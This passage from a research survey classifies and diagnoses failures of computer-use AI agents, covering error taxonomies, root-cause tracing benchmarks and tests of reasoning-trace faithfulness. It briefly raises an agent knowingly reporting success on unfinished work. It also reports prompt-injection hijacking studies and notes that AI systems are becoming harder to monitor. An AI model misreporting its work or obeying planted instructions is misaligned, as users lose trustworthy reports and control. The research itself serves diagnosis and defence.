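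Four other schemes categorize failures differently. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of web agents that also receive first-person images, has categories for perception, intent, linking (matching the request to the right item on a page), state control and verification. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) separates planning and specification from execution and grounding, with a third tier for failures to check and correct an action. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts failures into reasoning, control flow and action. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's plans rather than its clicks, and its six categories include misunderstood goals, violated constraints and hallucination (invented facts).

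| Scheme | Misperception | Misinterpretation | Misjudgment | Execution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | Observation | Understanding, or decision-making if the agent misread the user's intention | Decision-making | Action execution |
| *OSReward* | Perception or memory | Perception, or reasoning and planning | Reasoning and planning | Action |
| *EgoUseBench* | Perception | Intent or linking | No separate category | State control |
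| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | Execution and grounding, if the agent lost earlier context | Planning and specification | Planning and specification | Execution and grounding |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Action |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | Hallucination, in part | Goal understanding or tool use | Constraint violation | Not covered |

Most of these schemes separate clicking errors from planning errors, but they are much worse at separating misinterpretation from misjudgment, which *OSReward* and two others put in the same category. This may not matter to a developer deciding whether to work on clicking or planning, but it would matter to the bookkeeper, because an agent that misunderstood the request could get the same label as one that knowingly destroyed the only copy.

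### Where the schemes disagree

**Misreading the user's intention.** The agent that took "last year" to mean the latest year in the list misread what the bookkeeper wanted. Ezell and colleagues list misinterpretation of a user's intentions under decision-making, and *TRAIL* (2025), a scheme for labelling errors in agents' logs, puts misunderstood tasks there too. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies Endsley's levels to AI agents and places the agent's understanding of what the user wants at comprehension. Misinterpretation is the better label, because a clearer explanation of the request would have changed what the agent did. There is still a case for decision-making, since settling on a goal is part of deciding.

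**Forgetting an earlier instruction.** The schemes classify this error differently. Ezell and colleagues put forgotten goals under decision-making but inadequate memory capacity under observation. *OSReward* puts the error in its memory category, *EgoUseBench* counts following an obsolete requirement as an intent error, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* treats lost context as an execution failure. Endsley's taxonomy would make it a Level 1 error.

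In a long run, the program may cut or summarise older material, including instructions, to fit the model's input limit. If the agent broke an instruction that was lost this way, it misperceived, and the program needs fixing. *Diagnosing with Insights* calls this insufficient context and has a separate label, context miss, for information that was still in the history but that the agent overlooked. A context miss is also misperception. If the agent restates the instruction in its reasoning trace and then breaks it, it has not forgotten the instruction, so the investigator should consider misjudgment.

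**Clicking the wrong place.** *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, defines a grounding failure as one where the target is right but the action lands elsewhere. *OSReward* calls this an action error. A person can see a button correctly and still miss it when clicking. In a VLM, the computation that reads the screenshot also produces the coordinates, so a bad coordinate may mean that the model located the button wrongly. Calling the failure an execution error is still reasonable if the trace names the right button and the click falls beside it. If the agent chose the neighbouring button because it misread the label, the failure is a misperception. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* puts wrong coordinates and wrong controls in one category, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

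**Inventing a screen element.** *OSReward* classifies an invented element as a perception error. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the training of a computer-use agent, lists it with misclicks as a grounding error, while *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* counts a plan built around a nonexistent feature as a planning failure. These may be different mistakes. An agent that reports an Export button that isn't in the screenshot has misperceived the screen. If the agent instead plans to use an Export menu because an older version of the software had one, the mistake is misinterpretation, because the agent has a wrong mental model of the software, like the hospital staff with the unfamiliar syringe pump.

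*OSReward* files **declaring success too early** under reasoning and planning, *Diagnosing with Insights* under control flow and *EgoUseBench* under verification. Ezell and colleagues would probably put many cases under action execution, which in their scheme includes failing to respond to feedback from tools. These labels don't explain why the agent stopped. It may have missed an error message, or taken "Saving" to mean "saved". It may also have recognised that the work was unfinished and reported success anyway, in which case its user can't rely on its other reports either.

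**Obeying text planted in a web page.** *TRAIL* lists a model's inability to tell its instructions from instructions in the data as a cause of bad decisions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, place the failure earlier, in the model's perception of where a text comes from. Because outputs alone cannot show whether a model misperceived the source or perceived it correctly and ignored the rules, they trained classifiers on models' internal states to estimate where the model took a text to come from. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack agents, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

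That is good evidence against treating such failures mainly as misjudgments, at least in the models they tested. It also makes a misinterpretation by Copilot more plausible, in which it took the hidden commands for its user's request, though nobody has published the records that would confirm this. A human clerk rarely makes that mistake, because a stranger's letter is easy to tell apart from the employer's instructions, whereas a language model receives its instructions, the web page and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text.

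**Never opening a file that held the answer.** Suppose the bookkeeper had written down which folder to keep in a file on the disk, and the agent never opened that file. When the agent pressed Delete, it lacked a fact it needed, which is misperception. Jones and Endsley would probably have coded a similar omission by a pilot as failure to monitor. But an agent sees a file's contents only if it opens the file, so its lack of information also resulted from an earlier choice.

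This kind of error seems to be common. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through typed commands. It classed 57.9% of the decisive errors as epistemic, meaning roughly that the agent was wrong about the situation, and 32.8% as a lack of competence. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was a false premise about the task or the computer, from which the agent then reasoned consistently. An agent could have checked many such premises, but the percentage does not separate those from the rest.

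The label for the unopened note depends on what information the agent had. If the file was called "Read before deleting" and the agent skipped it to save time, the failure was a misjudgment. If the agent thought the note was about some other disk, it misinterpreted the name. If nothing suggested that the file mattered, the agent made no bad choice, and the failure was only a misperception.

### What breaks in the transfer

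All of these verdicts rest on the assumption that perceiving, understanding and deciding can fail separately. But in an end-to-end model, a single network turns the instruction and the screenshot into a click, and nobody designed one part of it to perceive and another to decide.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for a division between perception and reasoning that training might have produced inside a VLM. A VLM processes its input through a series of layers. To find which layers use visual information, the researchers took pairs of images that differed in one detail, swapped the image data at one layer and checked whether the answer changed. To find which layers the model needs for reasoning, they skipped one layer at a time while it solved problems in text, mostly mathematics. Simple recognition depended mainly on the early layers, while reading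 text and counting also needed the middle ones. Reasoning depended mostly on the late layers.

So there is some separation, but it is rough. Li and colleagues divided the layers into thirds, which they describe as a reference frame "rather than precise architectural boundaries". *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports a band of middle layers where perception and reasoning appear intertwined.

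An experiment with simple shapes shows how this can prevent a diagnosis. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, gave four VLMs separate tests of naming an object's colour, comparing numbers of dots, judging positions and recognising partly hidden shapes. When they answered without writing out their reasoning, the models averaged between 87% and 91%. The researchers then asked them which side of a picture had more red circles when some of the shapes were partly hidden. Average accuracy fell to 58.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

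In Endsley's terms, miscounting red circles is an error of comprehension if the model perceives the individual elements well, as these models did, though most people would call it a failure to see. When the models could reason in writing first, average accuracy rose to 75.5%, although one of the four did slightly worse. Much of the needed information had apparently reached the network. In some late layers, Xu and colleagues could still read off the correct answer, but replacing the image data there no longer consistently affected the model's choice. Finding a fact inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the agent used it.

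The human schemes also explain errors by a person's attention, workload and training, which agents lack or have in another form. Investigators at Three Mile Island could find out what the operators had learned about the pressurizer, but a model's training is much harder to trace, even for its developer. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial, may have combined to cause it.

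An agent doesn't get tired, but it may run out of its allowance of text or computing time. "Attention" in a neural network is a set of numerical weights. Lou and colleagues suggest using these weights as rough evidence of what an agent noticed, though they warn that many systems reveal little about them. HFACS's skill-based errors are even harder to carry over, because they depend on a difference between what a person does deliberately and what they do almost without thinking. A model may write a page of reasoning before one click and nothing before the next, but it is unclear whether this is the same difference as in people.

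*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) objects to labels based on symptoms. An agent stuck in a loop and an agent that gradually breaks a safety rule may both get the label "planning failure", even though they come from different design defects and need different repairs. This criticism is fair for the broad categories, but less so for a finding such as "the program dropped the instruction from the model's input", which already identifies the defect.

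### The case for using the labels anyway

The human categories never depended on the brain having a separate part for each. *Position* (2025), a paper on how VLMs should combine vision and language, notes that biological vision does not keep the two apart either. An investigator who concludes that the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood the light is claiming that they saw it and would have acted differently with a correct account of what it meant. A claim of that kind concerns inputs and outputs, so someone can test it on a single network.

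*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) applies Endsley's three levels to humanoid robots, whether they have separate modules or one large model, and gives each level its own check. The perception check measures how many relevant objects the robot detects and how many of its detections are false. The comprehension check tests whether the robot interprets those objects correctly, and the projection check tests whether its predictions are well calibrated and how far ahead they stay accurate. If a robot does well on one check and badly on another, its designers know where to start looking, even if the failure turns out to involve several levels.

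Engineers seem to find the divisions useful. In a survey for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), one practitioner wrote that separating cognition, perception, tooling and environment made failures "easier to reason about". This is weak evidence, because the paper presents the comment as an example of positive feedback. Engineers can also find a scheme easy to reason with and still reach wrong answers.

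Basing labels on the record of the agent's inputs and actions is a better safeguard. *EgoUseBench* counts a perception error when the agent's behaviour relies on a visual property that contradicts the images it had already received. Two people can check for such a contradiction without agreeing on what a network perceives.

It also helps to give each failure several labels instead of one. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) records who or what was responsible for a failure separately from its mechanism, the stage of the work and the capability involved. For a forgotten instruction, an investigator could then record that the scaffolding was responsible, that the mechanism was lost context and that the harm came during execution.

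## Reading the record to find where a run went wrong

Failed runs usually contain several mistakes, so an investigator has to find the one that caused the failure before labelling it a misperception, for example. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, about 7.6 per run, and judged only one per run responsible for the failure. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. Another 7% were never repaired but made no difference, as when an agent miscounts its search results and never uses the number.

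An investigator who reads the record from the beginning and stops at the first mistake may blame one that the agent later corrected. Reading backward reduces this risk because it starts from damage that remained when the run ended.

### Tracing backward from the failure

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, set out a procedure for reading backward and applied it to failed runs on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. In one run, the agent had to total monthly sales in a spreadsheet and draw a line chart. The finished chart had points but no lines between them. An investigator would trace that failure as follows:

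1. Confirm the visible failure. The task asked for a line chart and the file contains only points, so the failure is real and not a scoring mistake.
2. Walk backward from the last step. At each step, compare the screen before the action, the agent's stated intention, the action itself and the screen afterwards.
3. Skip steps that only inherit an earlier mistake. The agent's last clicks in the chart wizard would have been fine if it had selected the right kind of chart.
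4. Stop at the root-cause step, the earliest step at which a new mistake entered the run and led to the failure. At step 21, the agent reasoned that "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted.
5. Label the mistake, cite the evidence and write down what the agent should have done. Two annotators independently chose step 21 and labelled it a misrecognition, which is a kind of perception error. The agent should have selected "Points and Lines" before going on.
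6. Record how confident the diagnosis is, which depends on whether another explanation remains plausible.

The investigator has to look further back than the first plausible root cause. If the agent had tried to select "Points and Lines" at step 20 but its click had landed on the wrong entry, step 20 would be the root cause and the label would be an execution error, even though the agent also failed to notice the result.

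Writing down the correction helps to label the error. The agent misperceived if the correction is to read the highlighted entry, but made an execution error if it is to move the click. As a further safeguard, Qi and colleagues' diagnostic system counts something as an error only if it can quote both the agent's wrong commitment and what that commitment contradicts, such as the task instruction or an earlier result.

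All four of the bookkeeper's runs trace back to the same click, so labeling the error as misperception, misinterpretation or misjudgment requires the screenshot the model received, the coordinates it output and some evidence of what it believed.

### What the annotators found in 204 runs

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues collected 204 failed runs, 144 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 30 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 by Qwen 3.5. For each run, annotators marked one step as the root cause and assigned one of 30 subtypes, which are grouped into five categories.

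| Category | Runs | Most common subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Task reasoning and control | 110 | Dividing the task up badly (23), wasting steps (21), misjudging progress (18), wrong settings for an action (15), breaking a stated constraint (11) |
| Perception | 36 | Misunderstanding the meaning of something read correctly (14), overlooking something visible (11), misreading (8) |
| Grounding and interaction | 25 | Wrong coordinates or element (21), wrong kind of click, drag or typing (4) |
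| External or system | 13 | Faulty task or scoring (10) |
| Other | 20 | Attempting an impossible task instead of reporting it (20) |

The reasoning and control category accounts for 54% of the failures but, like the similar category in *OSReward*, covers several kinds of mistake. In 7 of its 110 runs, the agent misread the result of its own action, which is misinterpretation. In 4, it lost or invented a memory, which is misperception. In 9 more, its action did not match its stated plan, so these look like execution errors. The other 90 have labels such as "constraint violation" that describe what the agent did but not whether it held a false belief. These 90 runs, 44% of the whole collection, could be misinterpretations or misjudgments.

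The perception category is also broader than misperception. In 14 of its 36 runs, the agent read the screen correctly but misunderstood what it meant. Excluding those runs and adding the 4 memory failures gives about 26 runs of misperception, or 13%.

Two annotators labelled each run before discussing it. They agreed on the root-cause step in 85.8% of runs, on the category in 94.6% and on the subtype in 85.8%. If both used the categories in roughly the final proportions, their agreement on categories corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92. The two experts in the German anaesthesia study reached a kappa of 0.48 when they assigned errors to levels. The annotators of agent runs had a much fuller record, with screenshots, click positions and the agent's written reasoning for each step.

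However, the annotation tool displayed a diagnosis proposed by a model, which annotators could consult while they worked. They probably did not simply copy it, since the models that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested matched the final human labels on the exact step in fewer than half of the runs. But a shared suggestion would still tend to increase agreement, because it could draw both annotators to the same part of a run. All the annotators also belonged to the research team. The agreement figures are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what independent investigators would achieve.

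People seem to agree less on the critical step when runs are longer. In Qi and colleagues' own benchmark, three people labelled that step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120.

### How well models trace a failure

Tracing a failed run by hand takes a long time, so several groups have tried to automate this. CUADebugger, the system in *CUADebug*, gives a model an index of the steps and lets it request the screenshots before and after any of them. The model works backward and submits a step, a label, the evidence and a correction. For comparison, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also had each model diagnose every run in a single pass, without choosing which steps to inspect.

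These are the results on the 144 Claude runs, as shares that matched the human labels:

| Diagnosing model | Category, single pass | Category, CUADebugger | Exact subtype and step, single pass | Exact subtype and step, CUADebugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 53.5% | 11.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44.4% | 57.6% | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.3% | 61.1% | 4.9% | 15.3% |

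The category scores are less impressive when compared with a fixed answer. Annotators put 76 of the 144 runs under reasoning and control, so always answering "reasoning" would be right 52.8% of the time. All three models did worse than that in a single pass. With CUADebugger, Gemini beat the fixed answer by one run, Qwen by seven and Claude by twelve. A fixed answer would be useless for diagnosis because it would never find a perception error, but the comparison shows that little of the headline accuracy reflects an ability to tell the categories apart.

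Finding the step is a fairer test, because always guessing the same step number would not be right for half of the runs. CUADebugger named the exact step in 25% to 29% of the Claude runs and came within two steps in 45% to 48%, which is often close enough to show a person where to look. On the smaller sets of Gemini and Qwen runs, inspecting individual steps lowered the category score in four of six comparisons, but 30 runs are too few to say much about any one model.

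Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a model could work out the categories for itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro began with an empty taxonomy and read the Claude failures one after another, adding, splitting, merging or refining subtypes. The researchers repeated this with four random orderings of the cases. No two of the resulting taxonomies shared a subtype name. The only one that covered all 144 cases ended with 40 subtypes and was still growing.

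The four taxonomies were more alike in meaning. When a model translated them into the human scheme, each covered between 15% and 28% of the human subtypes, and all four together covered about 40%. Three of the orderings ended after 47 to 55 cases, so the models had partly read different failures. Even so, if a developer lets a model invent its own categories, the resulting percentages will probably depend on which failures the model reads first.

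### Re-running a task with a diagnosis

A diagnosis may be useful even if it identifies the wrong step. To test this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues restored the 144 failed Claude runs to just before the root-cause step and let Claude continue with different kinds of help.

| Help given to the agent | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| A record of its earlier actions | 13.9% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose itself | 15.3% |
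| CUADebugger's diagnosis | 28.5% |
| CUADebugger's diagnosis, with lessons from earlier failures | 29.9% |
| The human annotators' diagnosis | 31.9% |

The full system recovered 43 failures, while an agent given only the record of its actions recovered 20. Some of those 20 were probably luck, since an agent can fail a task on one run and succeed on another. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%.

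The doubling doesn't clearly show that the diagnoses were correct, because an agent with a diagnosis also received other help. It was given summaries of the steps the debugger had inspected, and after each action other programs described the screen, read out visible text and predicted where it should click. These aids could have corrected a perception error that the diagnosis missed. The starting points also differed. Most conditions, including the full system, restarted from the step chosen by human annotators, and only the diagnosis without lessons restarted from a step the machine had chosen. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison of whole packages.

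The small gap between machine and human diagnoses is another reason for caution. Gemini, which produced the machine diagnoses, had matched the human annotators' exact step in only 29% of runs, yet its diagnoses led to almost as many recoveries as the human ones. Either a roughly correct diagnosis is enough to get an agent past its mistake, or much of the gain came from the rest of the package. In a second experiment, every condition continued from the end of the failed run. The recovery rate was 12.5% with only the history and 25.7% with the full system, so the choice of restart step does not explain the gain.

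### Whether every failure has a root-cause step

The idea of a single root-cause step comes partly from Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined its answers by what would have happened otherwise. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run as it would have gone if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$ and every later action had been correct too. A mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ is decisive if

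$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

The right answer is the earliest decisive mistake.

Taken literally, this definition covers too many mistakes. If all the later actions are correct, fixing almost any mistake leads to success, including one the agent soon repaired itself. The annotators therefore had to judge which mistakes were serious enough to count. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them.

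The task was also hard for models. Of three methods, the best at naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best at naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On the short runs of automatically generated systems, GPT-4o did worse than random guessing when it read the whole log at once. It did better when it read the log one step at a time.

*AgentDebug* (2025) introduced AgentErrorBench, which applies the same idea to single agents. It contains 200 failed runs, 100 from ALFWorld (a text-based household simulation) and 50 each from GAIA (a set of research questions) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). Its categories are memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level failures, so misreading the surroundings has no category of its own. The accompanying debugging system was 17% more accurate than the strongest alternative at finding the step where a run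 went wrong, and its feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms.

Newer models score higher on Who&When, but not high enough for an investigator to rely on them. Qi and colleagues gave seven recent models only the failed run. The models named the exact step where the run went wrong in 29% to 47% of runs from automatically generated systems and 12% to 28% of runs from the hand-built one. On AgentErrorBench's household tasks, no model exceeded 19%. Qi and colleagues' own system reached 26% by following each error to see whether the agent repaired it.

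Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a much stricter definition of a decisive step. They studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers by changing records in a database. They counted a step as decisive only if it was the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They checked this by replaying runs against a fresh copy of the database.

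Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had a decisive step. In most of the rest, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the job. The bookkeeper's agent took a decisive step when it pressed Delete, because nobody could recover the folder afterward. The mistake in the chart wizard would not count, because the agent could have changed the chart type at any time before the run ended.

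For failures without a decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif followed a convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up. This made the labels easy to predict. On three sets of runs dominated by giving up, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. On a set with more harmful changes to the database, the same rule was right 15% of the time. When they scored only failures with a decisive step confirmed by replay, the rule was barely better than chance.

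Guessing from position alone works much less well on Who&When, where the best such rule is right 12% to 16% of the time. The newer models score well above that on its automatically generated runs, so they must be relying at least partly on the content. On the hand-built system's runs, the weakest of those models and the best method in the original paper did no better than the rule.

The convention also lowers the scores of judges that look for an earlier cause. On two of the sets where agents mostly gave up, Naagarajan and Streif told a Mistral model that the answer for such runs was the point where the agent gave up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on the other. Much of its apparent failure had come from using a different definition of "decisive". When an agent stops with the task still achievable, an investigator will usually learn more by asking why it stopped,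 including whether it knew the task was unfinished, than by searching for the step that ruined the run.

### Scores that need no diagnosis

The wording of a step, like its position, can give the answer away. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words of individual steps in Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose creators insert an error into a run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. The classifier had no information about how steps related to one another, so it could not have checked a claim against earlier evidence. It still found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning. GPT-4.1, reading whole runs from one of those systems, found the faulty step in 58.8% of them.

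In that system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned to exploit this and scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of the three untrained models they tested this way fell by at most 9 points.

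Models have shown more promise at diagnosing natural failures. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both inserted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 54.5% of the natural ones, compared with 20.0% for a classifier that read one turn at a time. Inserted errors may be a poor substitute for the mistakes agents make on their own.

Xu and Gao also deleted the agent's reasoning from each run, leaving the rest in place. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which weren't trained on the benchmark's labels, then found only 11% to 15% of the faulty steps, a drop of 42 to 46 points. The models had relied mostly on the agent's own account of what it was doing.

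### What a reasoning trace can show

Human investigators also rely on that account. In the chart case, the label depends on the agent's statement that "Points and Lines" was already selected. Without that statement, the screenshots would also fit an agent that thought a line chart needed only points (a misinterpretation) or one that noticed the wrong selection and didn't bother to change it (a misjudgment).

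A trace may be unreliable because it describes the screen wrongly or because it has little to do with why the agent acted. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) points out that outsiders can check for the first problem by comparing each statement with the image, but the second depends on processes inside the model that they usually can't inspect. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers correctly, but its reasoning neither fits the picture nor matches the answer.

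*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that control vehicles, explains how to show that a trace drives behaviour. Suppose a model writes "lane keeping" and then outputs a path that stays in the lane. If the words drive the path, replacing them with "turn right" should make the path turn right. If the path still stays in the lane, the camera image must have influenced it without going through the written words. Reading the original trace could not have revealed this, because the words and the path agreed.

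The same problem affects agents that operate phones and computers. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) warns that written reasoning does not necessarily explain a model's behaviour, and that the problem is worse in these agents because perception, reasoning and execution are closely coupled. Rahman (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models*, treats a trace as one more piece of behaviour to examine. Rahman's method combines three checks, none of which is sufficient alone: it compares the trace with what is visible, follows how the stated beliefs change, and then alters the visual evidence to see whether the behaviour changes too.

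In a failed run, an investigator can still learn a good deal from a trace, but different statements deserve different amounts of trust.

A correct statement about a specific fact is good evidence against misperception. If the bookkeeper's agent correctly writes that the upper folder is called Invoices_2026, it could almost certainly read the name. But the statement does not show that the agent used the name when it chose where to click.

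A false statement about the screen is also informative, since anyone can check it against the screenshot, but it does not explain how the error arose. The agent in the chart wizard may have misread the highlighted entry, or it may have assumed the right type was selected and never used that part of the image. Both are misperceptions, but a sharper screenshot would probably help only with the first.

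A trace with no mention of the full disk is only weak evidence that the agent overlooked the warning, because a model can use a fact without writing it down.

Stated motives are the hardest to check, because no screenshot can confirm them. If the agent writes that it deleted the folder to clear the warning, that may be the reason, or it may be a plausible explanation that had little influence on the click. Of the three labels, misjudgment depends most on such statements. Monitors typically read agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

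## Testing whether the agent saw what it needed

An investigator who can still run the model doesn't have to rely on its reasoning trace. They can show it the same screenshot again and test what it sees, in three steps:

1. Establish what was visible. The investigator opens the exact image that reached the model and looks for the needed fact. In the bookkeeper's misperception run, the last digit of each folder name is illegible, so the inquiry can stop here.
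2. Establish what the agent extracted. The investigator gives the model that image and asks for the folder names, without mentioning the deletion. Asking "Does the upper folder say 2025 or 2026?" would point the model to a digit that it may have ignored during the run.
3. Ask whether the action follows from the extract. If the agent lists both names correctly and still selects the wrong folder, its mistake probably came later.

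The second step can't establish what the model extracted during the run, because the model answers afterwards and a question about folder names may make it attend to them more closely than it did before. Repeating the question shows whether the model's answer is stable, but not whether the agent read the names the same way when it acted.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, give the test a formal version. Let $e(I)$ be the evidence that a model extracts from an image $I$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the procedure that correctly leads from that evidence, a question $Q$ and the decision to be made, $d$, to an answer. A perceptual failure occurs when $e(I)$ lacks the decisive fact. A process failure occurs when $e(I)$ contains it, but the model's answer $\hat{A}$ does not follow:

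$$\hat{A} \neq \mathcal{P}(e(I),\, Q,\, d).$$

A perceptual failure is a misperception, but a process failure could be a misinterpretation, a misjudgment or an execution error, and the test doesn't distinguish between these three. The test also requires someone to specify $\mathcal{P}$, which is easy if the question is which folder is called Invoices_2025, but harder if it is whether the agent should have asked the bookkeeper first.

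### One question, several cars

Dai and colleagues tested this by asking models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs that show several cars of different colours. A good response lists the colours or asks which car the user means. Their main set, drawn from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, has 457 ambiguous images and 330 in which only one object fits the question. They tested five models, but three of them (Gemini, GLM and Mistral) were tested on at most 100 images of each kind.

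Each model answered under four conditions. It got the question alone, or it first had to list the objects that fitted. In the third condition, the researchers marked the objects in the image but gave no advice on how to decide. In the fourth, they kept the marks and added a procedure: inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits, then decide how to respond. These are the shares of ambiguous images that each model handled correctly:

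| Model | Question alone | List first | Marks only | Marks and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 45.1% | 0.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.5% | 44.7% | 9.8% | 91.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |

With the question alone, the models gave a single unjustified answer for 95.8% to 100% of the ambiguous images. Marking the objects barely helped four of the five, as we would expect if they had already seen the cars. Adding the procedure raised all five models' scores to between 87% and 91%. They still answered directly on at least 99% of the unambiguous images, so the procedure didn't just make them ask every time.

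The most direct evidence of a process failure comes from the second condition, where models had to list the candidate cars and could list several but still answer about only one. The four models other than Gemini committed to a single answer in 49% to 85% of these cases, and Gemini did so in 10%. The effect is large for four models, but smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract says that models which correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95% of the time, but that figure matches the first condition, in which the models weren't asked for a list.

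For Gemini, by contrast, listing the objects was enough to fix most errors, and marking them worked nearly as well. Perhaps its default answers took too little account of the other cars, and it answered sensibly once they were pointed out. On a second set of images, listing worked better for Gemini (71%) than the full procedure did (61%). Gemini and Mistral therefore needed different help even though their default wrong answers were almost the same, and the default answers alone could not have shown this.

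The results for the other four may instead show that the models misinterpreted the request. Someone who asks about "the car" may mean the most prominent one, and a model could reasonably assume so. The last step of the procedure offers a choice between answering, listing and asking, so it may have corrected the models' idea of what the user wanted rather than their use of the evidence. That would still be a process failure, but a developer would fix it by explaining when to ask.

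### Knowing which fact to look for

The second half of the study shows that "the decisive fact" can be hard to determine. Dai and colleagues built VPAC-Bench, a set of photographs of activities such as assembly, cleaning and crafts. The model has to identify which stage an activity has reached, for instance whether a tool has touched an object yet. Each photograph shows a moment near the boundary between two stages.

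The five models were right 26.3% of the time on images of physical changes to objects. This rose to 55.7% when the researchers told them which two stages to choose between, and to 76.7% when the researchers also explained what to look for. The paper acknowledges that some of the last gain may come from a clearer answer format. In a separate test with three models, accuracy was 46.1% with general advice on using the evidence, 47.8% when the models had to work out the boundary between stages themselves, and 26.7% with advice about the wrong boundary.

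These models may often have missed the decisive detail because they didn't know it was decisive. Under the formal definition, this is a perceptual failure, since the detail never entered $e(I)$. In Endsley's terms, however, the cause could be a poor mental model, which belongs to comprehension. Human investigators had the same difficulty classifying the case of the anaesthetist who had no pressure reading because of an earlier failure to understand why it would matter.

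In the same study, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy on photographs of craft work to 42.9%, from 79.2% when the two stages were only named. If an investigator adds a hint and the agent still fails, the hint may have contributed to the failure, which limits what can be concluded from a failed repair.

### Asking for boxes instead of words

A list of objects could come from habit. A model knows that a pig has four legs without looking at the picture. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, therefore ask the model to draw a box around each leg, since each box has to point somewhere in the image. They also ask the original question again with a correct written description in place of the image. They then sort the wrong answers as follows:

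- If the boxes are wrong, the model failed to see.
- If the boxes are right but the model also fails with the written description, it failed to think.
- If the boxes are right and it succeeds with the description, it saw the evidence and did not use it.

To measure use more directly, they compare two images, $v$ and $v'$, that differ in one detail, such as a pig before and after someone has edited its legs. With $A$ for the boxes and $C$ for the answer,

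$$\mathrm{USE} = \Pr\left[\,C(v) \neq C(v') \;\middle|\; A(v) \text{ differs from } A(v')\,\right].$$

This is how often the answer changes when the model's own boxes change. Calculating it requires no answer key. The model's prior about pigs is also the same for both images, so it cannot explain a change in the answer.

Answers usually matched the boxes drawn on ordinary photographs but rarely matched those drawn on edited pictures that contradicted common knowledge. On the edited pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of questions but answered with the right number for 4.2%. It answered every question correctly from the written description. Showing the model its own boxes before it answered fixed the problem when the boxes were right.

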